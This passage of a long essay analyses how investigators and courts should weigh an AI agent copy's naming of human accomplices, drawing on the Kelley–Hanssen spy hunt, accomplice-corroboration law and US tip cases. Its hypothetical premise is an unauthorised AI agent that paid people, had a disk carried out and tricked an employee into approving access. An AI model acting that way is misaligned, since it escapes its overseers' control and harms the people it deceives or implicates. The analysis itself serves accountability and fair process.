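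Angleton also let Golitsyn read CIA personnel and operational files. In October 1964 Golitsyn named five employees as Soviet agents and said there could be as many as 30. Royden concludes that, except in Orlov's case, these accusations came from Golitsyn's theories and his reading of the files, not from anything he had learned in the KGB. An internal history, released as the CIA's *JFK Case* (2019), reports that the search led to secret investigations of more than forty serving officers.

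Once Golitsyn had read an officer's file, a match between his accusation and the file was no longer evidence. The same would be true of the copy's accusations if investigators gave it personnel records and asked who looked like a helper. Royden concludes that no defector should have access to an organisation's information beyond what he himself reported.

### Brian Kelley and the list that left out the FBI

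In the 1990s, the FBI searched for a spy who had betrayed many American operations. One was an investigation of Felix Bloch, a State Department official whom the FBI suspected of working for Moscow. Somebody had warned the Russians about the investigation before the FBI could catch Bloch. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* tells the story of Brian Kelley, the CIA officer who had uncovered the Bloch case. Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the case, and that investigators "eliminated everybody but me".

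Elimination can identify the right person only if that person is on the list, and Hanssen, who had warned the Russians, worked at the FBI. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that a 1993 report from a joint CIA-FBI team listed 40 CIA employees with access to lost operations but had no comparable list for the FBI. During the later search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them.

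The inspector general's summary refers to Kelley only as the "CIA suspect" and says that choosing him as the lead suspect was understandable at first, given what the FBI knew. The investigators then searched his home and found a hand-drawn map of a park where Russian agents had operated. They thought it marked the places where he left documents, but it was his jogging map. He lived a tenth of a mile from the park, and Hanssen lived even closer.

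Some of the FBI's clues were accurate. In 1999 agents asked one of Kelley's friends whether Kelley talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs. Hanssen had taken diamonds as payment from the KGB and did go to strip clubs. The agents had a partial description of the real spy and were trying to fit Kelley to it. Each detail that didn't fit should have made them less confident that Kelley was the spy.

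Kelley also passed a lie detector test. Later, an FBI agent posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to help him escape, and Kelley reported the visit the next morning. His lawyer, John Moustakas, told CBS News that the investigators treated the test result as proof that he was a perfect spy, and his report of the visit as proof that he had seen through the trick.

Spies can pass polygraphs, which is a good reason to give a pass little weight. The CIA review describes Karl Koecher, a Czech agent who passed one and became a CIA contract employee in 1973. But a pass could suggest guilt only if spies passed more often than innocent people, and there is no sign that the FBI had evidence of that.

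Moustakas was speaking for his client, but the inspector general similarly found that the squad was so committed to its suspect that it lost some of its objectivity. This was partly because the squad believed that the suspect had emerged from "an objective and scientific process". However, CBS News learned that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, and the inspector general found that several senior managers had serious doubts. Even so, the FBI sent prosecutors a 70-page report that expressed no doubts, and it withheld important weaknesses in the case.

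David Szady, who ran the investigation, defended it to CBS News, saying that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that the FBI eventually caught the right man. That fairly explains how the search began, but it doesn't explain why the investigators counted a passed polygraph against Kelley.

The FBI eventually offered money in Moscow for evidence that it hoped would convict Kelley, and obtained a Russian file on the spy that included a recording of a telephone call. The voice was not Kelley's. According to somebody who was in the room, the hard-liners immediately suggested that he had used a go-between. Then another listener recognised Hanssen's voice. Time's *The FBI Spy* dates the call to August 1986 and reports that the FBI also found two fingerprints on a piece of a plastic bag supplied by an informer, and matched them to Hanssen's. An FBI statement, *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case*,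 calls the original Russian documentation the turning point.

This evidence was largely independent. The recording was made years before Kelley came under suspicion, and it could have identified anyone. The FBI had bought it to use against him, but it could also clear him, because a voice either matches or doesn't. The map was much less useful because a drawing of a nearby park could not have shown that he was innocent. Even the recording of another man's voice did not persuade everyone until someone identified the speaker.

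The CIA had kept Kelley suspended for about a year and a half by the time the FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the FBI apologised five months later, under pressure from Congress.

No source ever named Kelley. The FBI reached him by reasoning about who had access, so his case doesn't show how far to trust a defector or an AI that supplies a name. Golitsyn did pick out a name, but from a list others had given him. In both cases, the investigators had a description that could fit several people and settled on the first good match. An AI that gives a full name hides this step, because nobody sees how little evidence it may have for the surname.

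These are well-known failures, so they can't show how often partial clues lead to the wrong person. The FBI also caught several real spies in the 1990s, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, and Earl Pitts, an FBI agent. But the failures suggest some ways to protect the people on the AI agent's list.

### Searching for evidence that clears someone

Before they examine Osei's records, the investigators should write down what they expect to find if he took the disk and what would clear him. The message "disk is out" left the night-shift account at a known time on 11 March. If Osei sent it while carrying the disk out, his badge should show him near an exit at about that time. If a camera shows him in another building when somebody moved the disk, he did not carry it, although he might still have helped in another way. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder for investigators to explain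 away a badge record that places him elsewhere by deciding that he must have lent somebody his badge.

They should also write down how much each result would change their estimate. If finding a piece of evidence would make guilt more likely, then searching for it and not finding it must make guilt less likely. In the planned payment search example, finding a payment raises the chance of guilt from 25% to 91%, and finding none lowers it to 12%. Investigators would find a payment for 16.5% of the named people, and the average of the two new estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 25%. A test that makes a person look guiltier whatever the result breaks this rule. Kelley's lawyer says this happened with the polygraph.

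Finding no evidence against someone helps to clear them only if the search could have found any that existed. After the Soviet Union arrested two of the FBI's most important sources in the 1980s, an FBI task force tried to find out which employees had known about them. It couldn't, because the FBI had controlled its documents so poorly. In 1987 it nevertheless reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Similarly, if the company's door system deletes its records after a month, finding no record of Osei's badge from an earlier date doesn't help to clear Osei.

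The investigators should then run the same checks on comparable people whom the AI did not name. For the disk, these are the other two users of the night-shift account, and the investigators should check all three users over the same dates and with the same effort. For the payments, a good comparison group is the 48 people who appear in the agent's files but not on its list. If the 2% estimate is right, the investigators should find one or two payments among them. If they find 15, the rate for innocent people is closer to 30%, and a payment to a named person is much weaker evidence than they thought.

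This comparison may also turn up the helper the list probably missed. Each of the 48 has about a 2% chance of having helped, and finding a payment to one of them would raise that person's chance to about 39%. That isn't enough to accuse anybody, but it is higher than the chance for someone when the only evidence is that the AI named them. Because the check exposes more innocent people to scrutiny, it should start with records the company already holds, and whoever runs it can report the number of matches without the names.

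Finally, somebody who has not seen the AI's list should review the file. For the disk, the reviewer gets the same records for all three users of the night-shift account, including the evidence in each person's favour, with names replaced by letters. The reviewer then says which of the three, if any, the evidence implicates. In a small company the reviewer might recognise people from their shifts, so an outsider would be better.

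The reviewer should not work for the team that questions the copy. In 1959 an internal survey recommended that the CIA's Office of Security, not Angleton's staff, handle cases involving employees. The agency's inspector general gave a similar warning, which the CIA history calls sensible and says managers ignored. After the Hanssen case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that Justice Department lawyers take a full part in such investigations once suspicion settles on one person. They can do that only if the file includes the failed searches and investigators' objections.

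If the reviewer chooses the person the copy named, the investigators have evidence against Osei that does not depend on the copy's word. If the reviewer can't choose, the investigators still know that somebody used the night-shift account to report that the disk was out, but only the agent's list singles out Osei.

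## What corroboration courts require for an accomplice's word

Suppose a prosecutor charges Victor Osei, and the main evidence is the copy's statement that he carried the disk out. Courts have dealt with similar evidence for centuries, because people caught committing crimes often name others. Many legal systems don't let a court convict on an accomplice's word alone, and their rules set out what else the court needs. These rules weren't written for AI systems, but they are the most developed guidance on how much weight to give an accomplice's accusation.

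### Why courts distrust accomplices

An accomplice may blame somebody else to reduce his own share of the guilt, or in the hope of a reward. A judgment on the website Court Kutchehry quotes Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who thought it hard to take a person's life on the word of a witness who "swears to save his own". *La chiamata in correità e la ritrattazione delle dichiarazioni eteroaccusatorie del correo* (Callari, 2026), a study of accomplice evidence in Italy, reports that the European Court of Human Rights also accepts that such a witness may speak only for advantage or revenge. The court doesn't forbid this evidence, but it examines whether the trial as a whole was fair.

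Inside knowledge causes a different problem, because a robber can accurately describe the door, the time and the getaway car, and then name an innocent man instead of his brother. Everything the police can check will be true. In 1837 the English judge Lord Abinger told a jury that a guilty man can always relate the facts of his crime, so confirming those facts is no evidence that the person he names took part.

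A sincere AI system has no blame to shift. The concern about hope of reward applies only in part, because an offer might draw names from a model that simply treats it as a request for names. The concern about inside knowledge applies fully, because the copy has read the agent's files and can give the right time and door while sincerely naming the wrong person.

Courts also have reasons to distrust an AI that seldom apply to a human accomplice. A burglar usually knows who helped him, but an AI agent may have known its helper only as an account. It can therefore name the wrong person honestly, and rules that mainly test a witness's honesty will not catch the mistake. An investigator can also question a thousand fresh copies of the agent and report only the one that names Daniel Marsh. Nobody can prosecute a copy for perjury.

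### The Carolina and its five conditions

In *Peinliche Halsgerichtsordnung* (1532), a criminal code usually called the Carolina, the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V set detailed conditions for believing an accomplice. Courts under this code used torture to obtain confessions. Article 31 concerns a proven offender who names his helpers in prison, and it treats the naming as grounds for suspicion if five conditions hold:

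1. Nobody suggested the name. The questioner asked in general who had helped, and the prisoner thought of the person himself.
2. The questioner asked exactly how, where and when the person had helped, and about any other circumstance that could help to establish the truth.
3. Somebody found out whether the prisoner had a quarrel with the person. If he did, the court should not believe him unless he gave credible grounds that further inquiry supported.
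4. The named person was someone who might be expected to commit such a crime.
5. The prisoner stood by what he had said. If he withdrew it, the court had to weigh the circumstances, because some confessors were persuading prisoners to take back true accusations.

Even a naming that met all five conditions was not enough to convict anyone. Under article 22, a conviction required proof or the accused's own confession. Suspicion could at most justify torture, but torture could produce the missing confession.

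The ban on suggesting names suits AI systems very well, and it would exclude Daniel Marsh's name because the investigator mentioned his team first. Requiring details is also sound if somebody checks them. The other conditions work less well, because a sincere copy has no quarrel with anybody and the natural suspect may be someone the model named because of his job.

Consistency is also a poor test, because a copy may repeat the same error every time. Italian courts once required an accomplice to stick to his account, but Callari reports that they now let a judge rely on a retracted accusation if the judge can explain why the witness retracted it. When a copy changes its answer, investigators can look for the reason by comparing what was in its context before each answer.

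Article 21 of the Carolina is a closer parallel for some of the names. It forbade officials to imprison or torture anyone on the word of people who claimed to identify culprits by magic, and it ordered punishment for the fortune-tellers. Like them, a copy of an AI run from its weights alone has no way of knowing whether the people it names are guilty, however sincere it is.

### What modern rules require

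English law let juries convict on an accomplice's word alone. Court Kutchehry also describes the eighteenth-century case of *The King v. Attwood*, in which only an accomplice had identified two highway robbers. Twelve judges unanimously agreed that a jury could convict if it believed him. Judges later had to warn juries that convicting on such evidence was dangerous, so they needed to define what evidence would remove the danger.

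The best-known definition of corroboration comes from *R v Baskerville* (1916). Corroboration is independent evidence that connects or tends to connect the accused with the crime. It must confirm both that the crime was committed and that the accused committed it. Alexi's *What constitutes corroboration in a sexual assault case?* reproduces a Canadian judgment that quotes this definition.

In 1994 a section of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act, *Abolition of corroboration rules*, ended judges' duty to give the warning merely because a witness was an alleged accomplice. Judges may still give one. *R v Jason Stephen Gregory* (2000), a case summary from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, describes a man who appealed against two burglary convictions over the handling of these warnings. He lost because the law now left the matter to the trial judge, who had not acted unreasonably.

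US federal courts don't require corroboration either. In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), the Supreme Court found no absolute rule against convicting on an accomplice's testimony if the jury believed it, although it thought judges should urge caution.

Some American states are stricter. Section 60.22 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law forbids a conviction based on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the offence (New York State Senate, *Rules of evidence; corroboration of accomplice testimony*, 2014). California has a similar rule, which adds that evidence showing only that the crime happened, or how it happened, is not enough (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 1111*).

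In Italy, article 192(3) of the code of criminal procedure tells judges to assess an accomplice's statements together with other evidence that confirms their reliability. Callari describes how courts apply this rule. The judge first considers whether the witness is credible, including his past, his relationship with the people he names and why he decided to talk. The judge then considers whether the account is precise, consistent and spontaneous. The judge turns to outside evidence only if the account passes, and that evidence must concern this defendant's part in the crime. It doesn't have to prove guilt by itself, since evidence that did would make the accomplice's word unnecessary.

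| Rule | Conviction on the accomplice's word alone? | What other evidence must do |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina, 1532 | No | Prove guilt, unless the accused confesses |
| England after *Baskerville* | Yes, after a warning | To count as corroboration, connect the accused with the crime |
| England since 1994 | Yes; a warning is optional | No fixed requirement |
| US federal courts | Yes | No fixed requirement |
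| New York | No | Tend to connect the defendant with the crime |
| California | No | The same; proof of the crime alone is not enough |
| Italy | No | Confirm the statement, including this defendant's part |

### The crime, the witness and the person named

Evidence can support an accomplice's statement by showing that the crime took place, that the accomplice is generally reliable, or that the person he named took part. Not all of these help to show that he named the right person.

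Some legal systems have required independent evidence that somebody committed the crime, but not of who did it. This was the local law in a case about a 1948 killing in what is now Lesotho. Legitquest reproduces the judgment of the Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from British territories. Under that rule, a missing disk at the hypothetical company would count as corroboration whoever the copy named.

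The Supreme Court of California considered a jury instruction under an old abortion law, which required "other evidence" to support the woman's testimony. The instruction allowed jurors to rely on evidence that didn't connect the defendants with the offence if they were satisfied she was telling the truth.

For an AI system, this is probably the most misleading kind of support. Even if the logs confirm nine out of ten acts in the copy's account, the account can still be wrong about the people, as it was about Anna Keller.

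Courts also differ on whether the outside evidence must have evidential value without the accomplice's story. In a California case from 1875, reproduced in CounselStack's *People v. Thompson*, the trial judge told the jury that it must. New York adopted a similarly strict test in 1980, but its highest court relaxed it in 2010. *Accomplice Testimony Corroboration Insufficient Under Law Read to Jury* (Freeman, 2013) quotes a later court's view that New York requires "only enough nonaccomplice evidence" to assure the jury that the accomplices' evidence is credible.

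The stricter test is safer when an AI names an accomplice. Suppose Osei's phone was near a storage unit on the evening of 11 March. The phone record alone means very little, because he may live nearby. If the copy then says that he delivered the disk there, the record looks damning. But the copy may have invented the delivery or taken the address from an unrelated file. If a court relies on the copy's story to interpret the phone record, and then counts the record as support for that story, it has very little evidence that is independent of the copy.

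### Whether accomplices can corroborate each other

In another Privy Council judgment, reproduced by Legitquest, two accomplices gave accounts of a killing that differed in some details but agreed in substance. There wasn't enough other evidence to implicate the people they accused. Each man's evidence could have corroborated the other's, but English judges traditionally refused to allow this for people involved in the same crime, since they could have agreed on a story beforehand.

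In 2012 Italy's highest court considered accusations by informers after a war between two Sicilian criminal groups, Cosa Nostra and the Stidda. Some informers were repeating what other people had told them. The court decided that one second-hand accusation could corroborate another even when nobody could question the original source, but it set conditions. The judge had to find each witness credible, check his relationship with his source, and rule out collusion between the witnesses. The accounts also had to agree about the accused's own role and come from different sources of information.

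Cabiale (2013), in *La "chiamata de relato" può avere come unico riscontro altre chiamate*, illustrates the last condition with a killer who says an accomplice told him who had ordered the murder. The accomplice gives the same name but says he heard it from a third man, who has since died. Although the killer and the accomplice cite different sources, both accusations come from the dead man, so neither can corroborate the other.

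Copies of a seized agent almost always fail this test. One copy may take Osei's name from the memory note of 11 March, and another from a later summary based on that note. Both answers come from the same note, so the copies can agree without conspiring.

A different agent with its own mailbox could meet the condition if it had dealt with Osei separately. But the useful evidence would then be its messages with Osei, which a court could read for itself.

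### Enzo Tortora

Enzo Tortora hosted *Portobello*, an Italian variety show with an audience of 25 million. Police arrested him on 17 June 1983 and took him to jail in front of photographers and television cameras. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, two informers from the Nuova Camorra Organizzata, a Naples-based criminal organisation, had identified "the one from *Portobello*" as its drug courier.

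The informers were Giovanni Pandico and Pasquale Barra. Pandico may have had a grudge. Another prisoner had sent the programme some handmade doilies to sell, the broadcaster lost them, and Pandico helped write increasingly hostile letters about the loss. Investigators suspected that "doilies" was a code word for drugs.

Investigators also had an address book linked to a Camorra member, in which they read a handwritten name as "Tortora". The name turned out to be "Tortona", and the telephone number beside it wasn't Tortora's. The two names differ by one letter, as do Keller and Kellner.

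After the arrest, other informers also accused Tortora, including Giovanni Melluso, who said he trafficked cocaine. A court convicted Tortora in 1985 and sentenced him to ten years. An appeal court in Naples acquitted him in 1986, and Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittal in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Enzo Tortora; TV Personality Who Was Convicted, Cleared* reports that he had been in and out of jail over 1,186 days. He died in 1988, aged 59. The broadcaster A&E reports that courts also reduced or overturned charges against other defendants from the same investigation.

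Article 192(3) didn't exist at the time. Callari explains that the previous code had no specific rule, and that lawyers disagreed about whether an accomplice's accusation was full proof, an indication or only a report of a crime.

A rule requiring proof of the crime would not have saved Tortora, since the Camorra was trafficking drugs. Evidence of the informers' general reliability might have hurt him, because they knew the organisation from inside and could describe much of it accurately. Requiring accusations to come from different sources would have weakened the later informers' evidence, because the arrest had been widely reported by then and they could easily agree with the first accusation.

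Under the New York or California rule, and with accomplices barred from corroborating each other, the notebook would have been the main support for the case against Tortora. If the name in it had been his, a court might well have accepted that it tended to connect him with the Camorra. The rule would then have protected him only if somebody rang the number in the notebook. To prevent the conviction, a rule had to require outside evidence connecting Tortora himself with the crime, and require the court to check whether that evidence could refer to someone else. Once the notebook failed this check, only the informers' testimony would have remained.

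The appeal court acquitted him without such a rule, by reassessing the evidence. People who distrust fixed rules can fairly cite the acquittal, although judges with the same freedom had convicted him a year earlier.

### When a machine makes the statement

Accomplice rules might not cover an AI system. Under California's rule, an accomplice is somebody "liable to prosecution for the identical offense", and nobody can prosecute a model. New York's rule covers witnesses who are immune or too young to prosecute, but only if they acted with the mental state that the offence requires. A prosecutor could argue that the mental-state requirement excludes the agent. If the court agreed and admitted the copy's statement, the accused would lose a protection he would have had against a human accomplice.

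A court would decide separately whether to admit the statement. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, only a *person's* statement can be hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because the program had made the assertion, but that a label typed by a person would have been.

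A copy's answer can be part machine output and part human statement, because the software that generates it may be repeating what a person wrote. If the copy names Osei because somebody wrote "Victor will take the disk out", a court that treats the whole answer as machine output would admit that person's accusation without the usual safeguards.

American defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Courts have generally not treated machines as witnesses, but they may still require the people responsible for a result to testify. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a defendant had the right to question the analysts who had certified that a substance was cocaine. By analogy, Osei's lawyer might be able to question the engineer who interviewed the copy, but the engineer doesn't know whether Osei took the disk.

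A court could also give the defence a duplicate of the copy, with the same files, to question. This would be an unusually thorough cross-examination, and it could show that the copy would accept another name just as easily. But the questioning still couldn't give the copy knowledge that the files don't contain.

Before a court admits machine output, the party offering it has to authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do so by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The distinction matters here because an engineer could prove that the transcript came from the seized copy without showing that the name in it was right.

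### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have also considered a reliability test for machine evidence. Rule 702 requires a human expert's testimony to be useful, to rest on sufficient facts, and to come from reliable methods, reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707, whose wording Law360 reproduces, would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert if Rule 702 would have applied to a human giving that evidence. It would exempt basic scientific instruments.

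Proposed Rule 707 has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's Standing Committee sent the rule back for revision and further study in June 2026. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference in the autumn. The rule was still a draft in late 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

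The critics disagree about what is wrong with the rule. The American Bar Association called it redundant, and Williams (2026) reports in the Proskauer article that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. Testimony in the committee's *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) argued that the committee should write standards for machines instead of borrowing the vocabulary of human experts.

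Even if judges adopt Rule 707, it may not cover an AI naming its accomplices. The rule best fits analysis, such as a program's comparison of two works in a copyright case. A statement like "Victor took the disk out" is closer to an ordinary witness's account of events, and Rule 702 wouldn't apply to such an account. A judge who did apply Rule 702's test would have good reason to exclude the list of twelve, since investigators expect only three of the names to be right and have no record of the agent's accuracy in real cases.

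### A strict rule or free evaluation

The alternative to a fixed corroboration rule is free evaluation, under which judges or jurors give each piece of evidence the weight they think it deserves. A name that the copy quotes from a signed message deserves more weight than one it guessed from a job title, but a fixed rule may treat them alike. A strict rule can also lead to the acquittal of a guilty person when there is no other evidence against them. And if a future system names accomplices correctly 99% of the time, a rule based on weaker systems may remain in force long after it has stopped being useful.

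Under fixed corroboration rules, the outcome can also depend on how the judge words the jury instruction. New York Appellate Digest's *Accomplice Testimony Corroboration Insufficient Under Law Read to Jury* describes a case in which the supporting evidence met New York's current test but not the older one. Because the trial judge had read the older test to the jury, that test applied and the evidence couldn't support the conviction.

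Italy's highest court favoured free evaluation in its 2012 decision and described article 192 as little more than guidance for judges. Cabiale agrees with the result but thinks the court went too far. A rule about how to weigh evidence can reduce the value of a statement, sometimes to nothing, so it does limit what a judge may conclude.

The best argument for a strict rule is that a jury may not see why the statement is weak. Osei's jury would hear a detailed account about him but wouldn't see the other eleven people on the list. Most of them are probably innocent, yet a jury could find an equally detailed account about any of them just as convincing. An expert could explain the results of the calibration trial, but the trial may not reflect how the agent behaves in a real case. The rule would also influence investigators, because they would know from the start that a copy's confident statement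 wouldn't be enough.

A strict rule would also do less harm when applied to an AI than to a human accomplice. What a human saw may exist only in his memory, so a court that refuses to rely on his word may lose the only evidence. When a copy has good grounds for naming somebody, they are usually a message or log that a court can examine directly. The rule would prevent a conviction mainly when those records are missing or don't identify the person, which is also when the copy is most likely to be wrong.

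Some guilty helpers would still benefit from this rule. If Osei really took the disk, used a shared account and never put anything else in writing, the copy's statement might be true and the court might still have to acquit him. That seems acceptable for criminal convictions while nobody knows how accurate such statements are. If agents build a long record of naming people correctly under realistic conditions, courts should reconsider the rule.

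### A candidate rule

A corroboration rule for AI namings could read as follows:

A court may find that a person knowingly helped an AI system only if evidence other than the system's statements:

1. records something that the person said or did, in a form that the system could not have created or altered;
2. tends by itself to connect that person with the act, and does so more strongly than it connects other people with similar access; and
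3. tends by itself to show that the person knew what they were helping with.

One piece of evidence may meet more than one requirement. Statements by copies of the system, or by other systems that relied on the same records, do not count as corroboration. If a questioner supplied the name, or nobody can trace it to a record from before the questioning, the court must ignore the naming.

The requirement to connect the person with the act follows *Baskerville* and the California rule. The phrase "by itself" prevents the copy's story from giving an innocent fact a guilty meaning. The comparison with other people is meant to catch mistakes like the one about Tortora's notebook. The requirement about knowledge is stricter than the American rules, because an AI's view of what somebody knew is only an interpretation. Even if all three requirements were met, the prosecutor would still have to prove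 guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The rule applies only to a court's finding that somebody helped, not to earlier steps such as a search.

The evidence against Victor Osei is not currently enough for corroboration. The message "disk is out" came from an account that three people share, so it implicates him no more than the other two. A payment from the agent wouldn't be enough either, because the agent could have ordered it without his knowledge.

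Suppose investigators then find door records, held by an outside security firm, that show Osei's badge at the loading bay when the disk left. Cameras show the other two users of the account in another building. This would connect him with the act, unless somebody had borrowed his badge. But his job might include moving disks, so the records and footage wouldn't show what he knew. If a friend produced a message in which Osei had written "keep this disk until the AI pays me", and the phone company's records confirmed that he had sent it, the case would meet all three requirements. The court could then consider the copy's statement alongside the other evidence.

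Anna Kellner's case is almost the reverse. If the company's server, which the agent couldn't alter, recorded her account approving the access request, and a camera showed her at her desk at that moment, she very probably approved it. If the American accomplice rules applied to the copy, a prosecutor could argue that this evidence was enough corroboration because it connects her with the act.

Under the candidate rule, the court still couldn't find that she knowingly helped. Apart from the copy's first answer, nothing suggests that she knew an unauthorised AI was behind the request, and the message about door badges carried a manager's name. Evidence that she had deleted the exchange before anyone discovered the agent might support the claim that she knew. But the court would have to consider why she deleted it, since an employee who realised she had been tricked might also have deleted it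 in a panic.

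## What may be done to a named person, and on what evidence

The company has to decide whether to let Victor Osei work his next night shift long before a court could try him. It can't wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a real accomplice could do more damage in the meantime. But about nine of the twelve people on the agent's list are innocent, and an apology won't undo some of the harm they could suffer.

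### Nine measures, from mild to severe

The table lists the measures roughly in order of how much they would harm an innocent person and how hard they are to reverse. The last column gives recommendations, not a summary of the law.

| Measure | Who can take it | Harm to an innocent person | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving records | Company or police | Almost none if nobody reads them | Any name, or none |
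| Discreet checks of records the company holds | Company | Some loss of privacy | A name traced to a record from before the questioning |
| Interview | Company or police | Anxiety and gossip | A traced name, and a record that needs explaining |
| Temporary limit on access | Company | Inconvenience, some suspicion from colleagues | The same, and access that could still do serious harm |
| Suspension | Company | Lasting damage to reputation | Independent evidence about this person, and no milder way to remove the danger |
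| Search of a home or private phone | Police, usually with a warrant | A serious intrusion | Independent evidence that the search will probably find something relevant |
| Arrest | Police | Jail, lost work, an arrest record | Independent evidence of the act and of knowledge |
| Charge | Prosecutor | Months of fear, expense and publicity | Enough evidence to convict without the AI's word |
| Public naming | Anyone who has the list | Permanent | A charge, at the earliest |

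The company should preserve records first, because doing so harms hardly anyone and because door systems and phone companies delete old data on a schedule. It can copy the mailboxes of all 60 people in the agent's files without opening them. It should do this before it interviews anybody, because a helper who learns of the investigation may start deleting messages.

Daniel Marsh's name shouldn't lead even to a discreet check on him, since it came from the investigator's own question. The investigators can still look into the password reset by checking everyone in the network team the same way. If Marsh did it, they are as likely to find out this way as by checking him alone.

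Publicly naming the person comes last, even though it takes only one e-mail, because nobody can make readers forget the name afterwards. By contrast, the company can restore a login in a minute, and a court can release a prisoner.

### What an employer may do and what only the state may do

In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless a contract, a union agreement or a law against discrimination or retaliation forbids it. So the company could often dismiss all twelve people lawfully, but it would probably lose nine innocent employees and still employ one helper.

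British law requires more of an employer. Employees who have worked long enough can claim unfair dismissal, and since *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), tribunals have asked whether the employer really believed the employee had committed misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated properly. An employer who relied on the agent's list alone would have trouble showing reasonable grounds or a proper investigation.

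A company can normally search its own servers and laptops, but only the state can force its way into Osei's home or lock him up. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and arrests, restricts the government and not private companies, so police have a reason to let the company do the searching. But if police ask the company to search an employee's bag, a court may treat the company as their agent and apply the same limits. The company should record who asked for each search and why. It should also tell the police where each name came from, because a list on company letterhead looks like the result of an investigation.

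### How American courts treat tips

Police often have to decide how to act on an accusation from a source they can't see. In the United States, they need "reasonable suspicion" to stop a person briefly and "probable cause", a higher standard, to make an arrest or get a search warrant. Three Supreme Court cases explain when a tip can meet either standard.

In 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of dealing drugs. According to the letter, she would drive their car to Florida, and he would fly down and drive it back full of drugs. The police confirmed that he flew to Florida, stayed in a room registered to her and set off north by car the next morning. A judge then issued a search warrant. The Illinois courts rejected the evidence under an older two-part test, which required separate reasons to believe that the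 source was truthful and that the source had a way of knowing.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant and replaced the two-part test with a judgment based on all the circumstances. Truthfulness and basis of knowledge still matter, but strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that a woman would leave a certain apartment at a certain time, get into a brown station wagon with a broken taillight and drive to a named motel with cocaine. Officers watched her drive towards the motel and stopped her. The Court called it a close case but found reasonable suspicion, largely because the caller had predicted movements that most people could not have known about in advance.

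In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him there, searched him and found a gun. The US Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. Anybody who could see the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the accurate description helped the police find the right man but did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun.

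The agent's list resembles the tip in *J.L.* The copy can give Osei's job title and shift correctly because it has read the staff directory. Those details don't show that Osei had anything to do with the missing disk, just as the plaid shirt in the tip didn't show that the man wearing it had a gun. Even if the copy correctly predicted that Osei would leave by the loading bay at 23:00 on Thursday, that would prove little, because it may have read the staff rota.

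The opinion in *Gates* also describes three kinds of source that deserve extra trust, but the reasons for trusting them apply poorly to a seized agent. An informant with an unusually good record need not explain every tip, but the agent has no record in real cases. An honest citizen would face prosecution for making up a crime, but nobody can prosecute a copy of an AI model. A detailed description of something the source claims to have seen counts for more than a vague one, even if the source's motives are doubtful, but a language model can produce such detail about an event that never happened.

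The flexible approach of *Gates* has a particular danger here, because a judge may let a vivid account make up for the lack of any reason to trust its source. The older two-part test, which New York's highest court kept under the state's constitution in 1988, suits an AI better because it doesn't allow this. Investigators can establish an AI's basis of knowledge more easily than police can with an anonymous letter, since they can trace where the name came from. If the trace ends at a message, the police can judge the message for themselves, and the copy's truthfulness hardly matters.

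It isn't clear whether a 25% chance could amount to probable cause, because the Supreme Court has refused to turn the standard into a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it let police arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine when none of them said whose it was. A prosecutor might argue that the same reasoning applies to the three people who share the night-shift account. The comparison is weak, because the Court thought that people in a small car with drugs were probably committing the crime together, whereas these three share an account because their employer told them to.

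### England requires a reason to arrest as well as suspicion

English law lets an officer arrest on reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard than probable cause. The officer must personally have grounds for the suspicion. In a 1996 case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords accepted that those grounds could come from an informer but said an order from a superior would not be enough. An officer who knew only that "the system has identified Osei" would have weak grounds for an arrest.

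The main difference is that the officer must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is *necessary*, for example to protect evidence or to stop the suspect from disappearing. If Anna Kellner is willing to come in for an interview and the company has already copied her mailbox, arresting her may be hard to justify. American constitutional law has no general necessity requirement. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a driver for a seat-belt offence that carried only a fine.

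### Fifteen wrongful arrests after a computer supplied a name

A company might tell its investigators to treat the agent's list as a lead only. Many American police departments have given the same instruction about facial recognition, and the results are the best evidence of how well the instruction works. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. It can do this even if the person isn't in the database, much as a model can answer "Who helped you?" with a name even if it has no helper's name to give.

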